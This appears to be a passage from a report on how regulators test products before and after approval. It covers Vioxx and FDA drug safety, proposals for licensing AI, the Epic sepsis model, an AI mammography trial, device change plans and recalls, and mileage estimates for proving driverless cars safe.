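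Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 8,076 patients, all with rheumatoid arthritis, took either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach and upper-gut problems per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Five years later, the journal's editors disclosed that the paper had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The full count was 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

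Merck's explanation was that naproxen protects the heart, much as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial alone could not rule this out. But the explanation was unlikely, because naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents in trials. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni and colleagues (2004) later pooled the randomised trials in the order they finished. They found that by the end of 2000, 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients already pointed to a risk 2.3 times as high on Vioxx. They argued that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier, which Merck disputed.

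The FDA had the VIGOR results in 2000 but could not order a company to change its label. It negotiated with Merck until April 2002, when the heart-attack figures went into the label's precautions rather than a boxed warning, the most prominent kind.

Merck's APPROVe trial, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps, settled the matter. It gave 2,586 people with a history of polyps either a standard dose or a placebo for a planned three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clot-related event, compared with 26 on placebo, or 1.50 events per 100 patient-years compared with 0.78. There were 21 heart attacks on Vioxx and 9 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004.

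APPROVe's rates show why short trials had little chance of detecting the extra risk. If those rates applied from the first day, a six-week trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on placebo would produce, on average, 1.7 events in the drug group and 0.9 in the placebo group, too few to support any conclusion. Bresalier and colleagues originally wrote that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which would have made short trials useless at any size, but a correction in 2006 removed that claim.

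David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This is a rough national extrapolation, but with around 20 million American users, it implies harm to something like 1 user in 200. That is far more common than a 1-in-10,000 reaction, which is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect. A placebo-controlled trial of a few thousand people lasting two or three years could have found the problem before approval, as APPROVe later did. Such a trial would have meant waiting some years for a painkiller that did spare people's stomachs.

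Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The FDA can now order a company to run safety studies after approval and to change a drug's label when new risks emerge. It can also require a risk plan, such as one that restricts a dangerous drug to specially trained prescribers. The Act also required the agency to build a system for searching medical records for signs of harm.

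### How often the safety picture changes

Vioxx was an extreme case, but safety problems are commonly found after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

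Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, one of them of Bextra, a painkiller from the same class as Vioxx. The FDA's initial approvals therefore nearly always stood, but the conditions attached to them were wrong about a third of the time, and it took years to find out. The count includes only problems that the FDA noticed and acted on, so it misses harms that nobody has traced to a drug.

Products that the FDA approved close to its review deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, and psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the rate. Drugs given accelerated approval, which allows thinner evidence for serious diseases, had 2.2 times the rate. These are associations, and drugs for seriously ill patients may be riskier however carefully they are tested.

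A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because the newer study also counts ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which make up most of its total. Under Downing's narrower definition, at most 12 of the drugs (23%) would count.

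The FDA increasingly plans for such discoveries. Of 110 products it approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one legally required follow-up study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Companies have often been slow to complete follow-up studies. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments five years later and submitted another eight for review, according to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell (2024) in *An FDA for AI?*. An approval that relies on later evidence is weaker if companies never produce that evidence, and a company already selling its drug has little reason to finish the studies quickly.

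### Side-effect reports and the Sentinel system

Much of what the FDA learns about a drug after approval still comes from reports of suspected side effects. Doctors and patients send these voluntarily, and manufacturers must pass on any they receive. The system is cheap and covers every drug. It detects unusual events well when they follow soon after a dose, because a doctor who sees a young patient's liver fail a week after a new prescription is likely to suspect the drug.

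However, most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, the 100 liver failures among a million users would yield six reports. The FDA also can't tell from the reports how many people took the drug without trouble, or how many would have fallen ill anyway. A doctor treating a 70-year-old's heart attack may never suspect the painkiller.

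Sentinel, the system that grew out of the 2007 Act, supplies the denominator, which is the number of people who took a drug. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program, which might count heart attacks among new users of two competing painkillers, and they run it and return the totals. Congress set a target of covering 100 million patients by 2012.

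The blood thinner dabigatran, which the FDA approved in 2010, shows the uses and limits of such records. Doctors soon reported many serious bleeds in patients taking it. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), three FDA officials writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, checked the rates in Sentinel's pilot system and found that bleeding did not appear to be more common than with warfarin, the older treatment. Doctors had probably reported so many bleeds because they were alert to problems with a new drug. A year later the FDA published a more careful comparison of over 134,000 Medicare patients, which adjusted for differences between the groups. In this comparison, dabigatran caused more bleeding in the gut than warfarin but less in the brain, and fewer of its users died.

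Records of routine care have this weakness because doctors choose drugs according to the patient. If they give the new drug to healthier patients, it will look safer than it is, and statisticians can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

### Approval on less evidence

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that researchers expect to predict longer or better life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that approval often follows a single main trial. Of the 52 cancer drugs in the newer safety study, 33 had since converted to full approval, 11 had left the market and eight were still waiting.

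Accelerated approval depends on the regulator's willingness to withdraw a drug later if it proves ineffective. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

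In February 2026 the FDA also lowered its usual requirement for ordinary approvals. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, a senior deputy, announced that the default would be one well-controlled trial instead of two, which had been the standard since the 1960s. The change was smaller than it sounded, because in 1997 Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and BioPharma Dive reported that many drugs had since been approved that way. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials still objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

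Some arithmetic shows what a second trial buys. An ineffective drug has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck at the usual threshold, and a 0.06% chance of passing two independent ones. Say that only one in ten of the drugs that companies test really works, and that a trial of a working drug succeeds 90% of the time. Then the share of successful drugs that are duds is

one trial: (0.9 × 0.025) / (0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 20%

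two trials: (0.9 × 0.025²) / (0.9 × 0.025² + 0.1 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.7%

With a better starting guess the gap shrinks. If half the drugs work, one trial leaves under 3% duds.

The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026, which sets out the one-trial approach in detail, acknowledges that the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when the disease and the drug's mechanism are not well understood. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a company with one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The draft also notes that two identical trials can share the same hidden flaw, so two different ones may be more convincing.

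A causal theory does reduce how much trial evidence the FDA wants. The agency has gone furthest with therapies tailored to a few patients with a known genetic defect. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the separate draft on a "plausible mechanism framework" that the agency issued for these therapies in February 2026.

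Relying on one trial instead of two also makes rare side effects easier to miss. Two trials with 1,500 people each on the drug have a 26% chance of detecting a 1-in-10,000 reaction, while one has a 14% chance. According to the draft guidance, trials good enough to prove effectiveness may be too small or too short to show safety, and companies may then need a larger, longer or additional trial. The change may do little harm if the FDA enforces that. Otherwise, more of the testing will take place after approval, when companies' record is poor. The final guidance will also depend on who runs the agency. Makary resigned in May, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect no permanent successor during President Trump's term.

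### Approval did not protect the manufacturer

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician gave her Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, by "IV push", a method of injecting a drug directly into a vein. The drug entered an artery instead and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid IV push. A Vermont jury decided that the warning was inadequate and awarded her more than $7 million.

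In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA and the jury. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. FDA rules allow a company to strengthen a warning first and seek the agency's approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have acted alone unless there was clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the court that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. Wyeth had known of at least 20 earlier amputations or cases of gangrene.

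In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito raised the serious objection that the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for all patients, while a jury sees one person who has lost an arm. If juries can second-guess the agency, companies may fill their labels with warnings that deter useful treatment. The majority replied mainly that the FDA had limited resources to monitor about 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers learn of new risks first. Shavell makes the same argument for using liability alongside a minimum standard, and it seems stronger the more a product's risks emerge in use.

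Despite the ruling, Congress can still pass a law that makes approval protect manufacturers more, as it did for the riskiest medical devices. The court also held in 2011 that makers of generic drugs can't face such suits over their warnings, because they must copy the original label. But manufacturers of brand-name drugs have a continuing duty after approval. Merck had FDA approval for Vioxx throughout, yet it agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims against it.

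### An FDA for AI?

People who want to license AI most often cite the FDA as the example to follow. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, compared foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms build products on) to the highest-risk class of medical devices. It proposed that developers would have to prove safety at approval gates and that scrutiny would continue throughout a model's life.

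In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, says the FDA's method best suits finished applications, because a regulator can ask whether they work for their purpose. For general-purpose base models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance, the institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation instead. At a minimum, it would require developers to document base models so that others can evaluate what they build on them. It takes no position on whether to create a new agency.

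Two of the institute's lessons fit the Vioxx record well. The first is that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company wants its approval. The FDA's long negotiation over one label fits this lesson. The second is that approval forces companies to produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. The institute adds that this should include evidence of benefit, because no one can weigh a risk against an unmeasured benefit.

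In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that new AI models might have to be proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the executive order that followed on June 2 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, which Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets as ruling out an FDA for AI. Opponents such as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fear that a government with licensing power would use it against companies it dislikes.

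Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, has a different doubt. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required testing plus a regulator who can reject a product based on the results. The two support each other, because companies test carefully when a sale depends on it. They argue that this works for drugs only because several other conditions hold. The product is a definite molecule, the regulator knows which firms are developing what, and trials are hard to hide. The likely harms are also mostly familiar, so regulators know to check the liver, for instance, and have established ways of measuring damage to it.

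Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, fit these conditions badly. A customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to other software, and either change can alter its risks. It therefore isn't clear when a changed model counts as a new product, or whether an incident with one version is good evidence about another. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may lack the access to test it properly. Some dangers also arise before an FDA-style regulator would step in, because a thief can copy and run an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug usually does no harm on the shelf.

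The deeper difficulty is measurement. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list the worst harms from AI, let alone assign probabilities to them. Developers do hire people to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, but these testers look for failures they can imagine. The paper compares red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which never included a severe enough fall in house prices. The comparison with drugs may make drug testing look slightly better than it is, since heart attacks were a familiar harm and the trials before Vioxx's approval still missed them.

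Some of the conditions could be met. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it through the owners of large data centres, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown approval to be impossible. They would build towards it through lighter rules that are useful anyway, including model registration, incident reporting, and common methods of testing and documentation. Regulators in different countries could try different versions and learn from each other.

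The FDA developed this way. The 1906 drug law only let the government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that repeating this history for AI would be a problem, because learning from experience assumes that the first disasters are small enough to recover from. They accept that the most catastrophic risks may need stricter rules from the start, even though approval tests are least developed for these risks.

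## Hospital software: a sepsis alarm, a cancer-screening trial and approved updates

The FDA already reviews learning systems, because American law treats much medical software as a medical device. By July 2025 the agency had authorised over 1,200 devices that use AI, according to the trade publisher TechTarget. But one of the most widely used learning systems in American hospitals came into use without FDA clearance.

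### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Epic had fitted the scoring formula to records from three healthcare organisations and then kept it unchanged. Hundreds of hospitals began using the program.

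Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA review, provided the doctors can check the basis of the advice themselves. In 2022 the FDA said in guidance that sepsis alarms fall outside this exemption, but hospitals had already been using Epic's alarm for four years.

In its information sheet, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

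In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the model. They compared the scores it had produced during 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their hospital with the patients' actual outcomes. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alarm setting, the model flagged 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have missed about 82%.

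Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alarm, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need to examine 109 to find one case, the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the cases, who had not received antibiotics in time.

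Singh said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic had identified cases partly from billing codes, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and changed only the point at which they stopped counting the model's predictions.

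| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until doctors first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the one that matters to a doctor who wants a warning, and there the model did slightly worse than chance. The drop is partly due to having fewer hours of data on each patient, which would hurt any model. Still, a certificate stating an AUROC of at least 0.8 could have been accurate under one way of counting but useless to the hospital that relied on it.

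An independent evaluator with old hospital records could have found all of this before release, without a new population or a change in the world. The episode is therefore better evidence against relying on a vendor's own tests than against testing before release.

Epic disputed the Michigan study, saying the hospital had set its alarm threshold too low. The threshold was 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed to a hospital group in South Carolina where fewer sepsis patients died after the model came into use. A single-centre before-and-after study published in 2023 found that the death rate among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the researchers treated the result as a hypothesis to test. But a mediocre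 alarm might help if it makes nurses look again at the right moment, and the AUROC doesn't measure that effect.

### Why one model performs differently between hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for published AUROCs of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Differences in counting explain some of this range, but hospitals also treat different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because very sick patients can look septic when they are not.

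The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common sepsis is, even when the model's error rates stay the same. Say the model catches 60% of septic patients and wrongly flags 12% of the others. If 6.4% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, the share of alarms that are right is

(0.064 × 0.60) / (0.064 × 0.60 + 0.936 × 0.12) = 25%

and if only 1.8% do, it is

(0.018 × 0.60) / (0.018 × 0.60 + 0.982 × 0.12) = 8%

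Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's past patients and uses a standard clinical definition, Sepsis-3. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the scores it produced in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

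The new version was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version running silently on the same patients. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

Most of the alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours.

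The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied widely. It was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's setting. The model was weakest at the two large referral hospitals, where more patients developed sepsis after days on a ward. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one. At Michigan, the researchers excluded the 30% of sepsis cases that lacked a reliable score for this reason. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases.

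Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts a patient as septic only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore cause the patient to be counted as septic, which makes the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version arrived. That is reassuring, but the old version's alarms had been prompting doctors for years, so the earlier rates may have been affected too.

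By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. All four health systems in the study had trained the second version on their own records before using it, so the study did not measure how it performs without that training. A certificate for "version 2" would have covered a method of producing models, and each hospital would have had to test its own model. Wong and colleagues recommend such local tests, but many American hospitals adopt prediction tools without them.

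### Testing the radiologist and the program together

None of these studies compared doctors who had the alarm with similar doctors who did not. A Swedish trial made that kind of comparison for breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reported the trial's main results.

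The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other group, an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk and used the score to send it to one radiologist or two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decisions.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

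Screening finds some tumours that would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not necessarily a benefit. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening missed these cancers or they grew quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that criterion.

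The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so even a trial of this size produced few of the events it was mainly designed to count. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

The trial's great strength is that it took place in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how badly a laboratory test can mislead. In that study, radiologists read 758 old examinations, half of them from women with cancer, whereas in real screening fewer than one in a hundred women have it. When the same images first went through routine screening, radiologists caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the laboratory they caught 81% and cleared 67%, presumably because they expected to find cancer.

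In the laboratory, adding AI then reduced the share of cancers that radiologists caught to 75% and raised the share of healthy women they cleared to 86%. Radiologists using AI in the Swedish trial caught more cancers, but a regulator with only the laboratory study might have concluded that AI makes radiologists miss them.

The realistic trial took years, though. The first women joined in April 2021, and the main results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara, but hospitals have been able to use version 2.1 since December 2024. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the highest risk score to 87.1% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%.

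So the update was better on average, but not in every case. The new version lowered 11 of those 737 cancers from the top score. Among 200 interval cancers, it moved 23 up to the top score and 24 down from it. It also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. Radiologists using version 2.1 would probably do better than those in the trial, but a study of old images can't show how they would react to the new scores.

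*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system tested on past mammograms from about 116,000 women found more cancers than the first human reader, 9.33 per 1,000 women compared with 7.54. When the British researchers ran the system in live screening, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate its threshold. A short period of silent running, in which the program scores new patients but nobody acts on the scores, can catch such a shift before it affects anyone.

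### The three routes and the predetermined change plan

American law does not require a trial like the Swedish one for most AI devices. A company can take one of three routes to market:

- **510(k) clearance** requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.
- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate.
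- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

Nearly all AI devices take the first route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people. Equivalence establishes rather little about how a learning system will perform at a new hospital, though it can be a reasonable shortcut for a catheter made of a slightly different plastic.

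A company normally needs a new FDA review before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily do that. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main food and drug statute, allowing the FDA to authorise a predetermined change plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without applying again. The law covers all kinds of devices, and submitting a plan is optional.

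The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, sets out the plan's three parts:

1. A description of each change, including whether the company will make it manually or automatically, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at particular sites.
2. A protocol for making and validating each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
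3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA's worked example is an imaging system that doctors use with a special drug and that highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the software to work faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above stated levels. After retraining, processing is 20% faster and accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original, so the maker records the change and releases the update without asking the FDA. Later the maker wants a version for use with a different dose of the drug. That change isn't in the plan and could affect safety, so the maker must apply again. In most cases, it must also apply if it wants to release a planned update that failed its tests.

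A plan can also cover new sources of the same type of input, such as another brand of scanner, or a patient subgroup that previously had too little data. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), applies to all three routes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for changes planned in advance.

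The FDA certifies a test that later versions must pass, which is a sensible answer to the problem that a certificate covers only one version. It also wants the company to compare each modified version with the original device. If each version were compared only with the previous one, ten updates could each lose one percentage point of accuracy and leave the device ten points worse without failing a comparison.

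However, the plan can't be better than its test, and a set of test images that never changes gradually loses its value. Local training makes testing harder still, because a plan for something like Epic's second version would need a test that every hospital could run on its own patients, with enough sepsis cases to give a meaningful result. In *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI*, written for a European project on medical devices, Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2023) warned that such plans are challenging to apply to systems that adapt to each setting and user. They wanted evaluation to continue after release, partly because the patients or the way people use the tool may change over time.

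### Recalls and monitoring

Recalls are a rough measure of how cleared devices perform after release. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall often means that a device is corrected rather than removed from the market.

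About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which could inflate that figure, but the pattern remained when the researchers estimated survival rates that allow for this. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, followed by around 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that, so many of the faults could evidently have been found at the start.

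Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar association among 903 devices, which makes the first result more credible. Neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip clinical tests may be careless in other ways.

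Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that expire unless the company produces confirmatory data. The second idea resembles accelerated approval for drugs, except that the clearance would lapse without the FDA having to fight to withdraw it.

A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety, because a device's faults can go unnoticed, just as a drug's side effects can. The sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, which the Michigan researchers discovered only because they checked the records of every patient, including those for whom no alarm had sounded. Epic's model would not have appeared in the recall studies, because they cover only devices that the FDA has authorised.

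In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect when it deteriorates. In December it announced a pilot called TEMPO, which lets makers of some digital devices for chronic illness supply them without the usual authorisation while they collect and report data on patients.

Devices built on language models are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the FDA said it would look for a way to label such devices in its public list. That November, its advisers discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. A chatbot that can discuss anything has no obvious predicate and no single error rate. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the 2016 exemption for software that advises doctors, which may allow some tools built on language models to reach hospitals without review, leaving any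 checking to the maker and the hospital.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The route a device takes to market also affects whether an injured patient can sue its maker. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from setting safety requirements for a device "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Most injury claims rest on state law, so manufacturers argued that the statute protected them from these claims.

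Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, apparently because of a faulty wire. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her suit proceed. The FDA had reviewed whether the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device, and had not required any particular design. The court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

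*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to try to widen Charles Riegel's artery. This device had full premarket approval, and the court held, eight to one, that a clause in the device statute barred the family's main claims. The FDA had weighed the device's benefits and risks, and the maker had to produce it almost exactly as approved. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect be adding a state requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. Drug law has no such clause for prescription medicines, which helps explain why Wyeth lost to Diana Levine a year later.

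*Lohr* applies to most AI devices, so their makers can generally still be sued. This roughly fits Shavell's argument for combining advance checks with lawsuits, since lawsuits remain available where the advance check is light. But a patient may struggle to win. Someone whom the sepsis model failed to flag would have to show that a doctor would have acted sooner after an alarm, and the doctor could have spotted the sepsis without one.

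The Supreme Court has not decided how *Riegel* applies to a device that has both premarket approval and a predetermined change plan. The reasoning in *Riegel* relied on the maker's duty to sell the device as the FDA had approved it. A company that retrains its software under a plan could argue that the FDA, by approving the plan, approved every version that passes the tests. The injured patient could reply that the FDA never examined the version that caused the harm.

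## Waymo and the number of miles needed to prove a car safe

A driverless car is a learning system whose worst failure is a fatal crash, and governments have counted fatal crashes for decades. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and the number of deaths per mile is well known. Researchers can therefore calculate how far a driverless car would have to travel to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

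### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation. They started from 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial with a small chance of a death. The rule of three then gives the distance a car must cover without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human rate:

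3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That figure applies only if nobody dies during the test. By the same statistics, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

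Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to support stronger claims, and did the same for injuries, which are much more common.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

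Estimating a death rate precisely takes many miles because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

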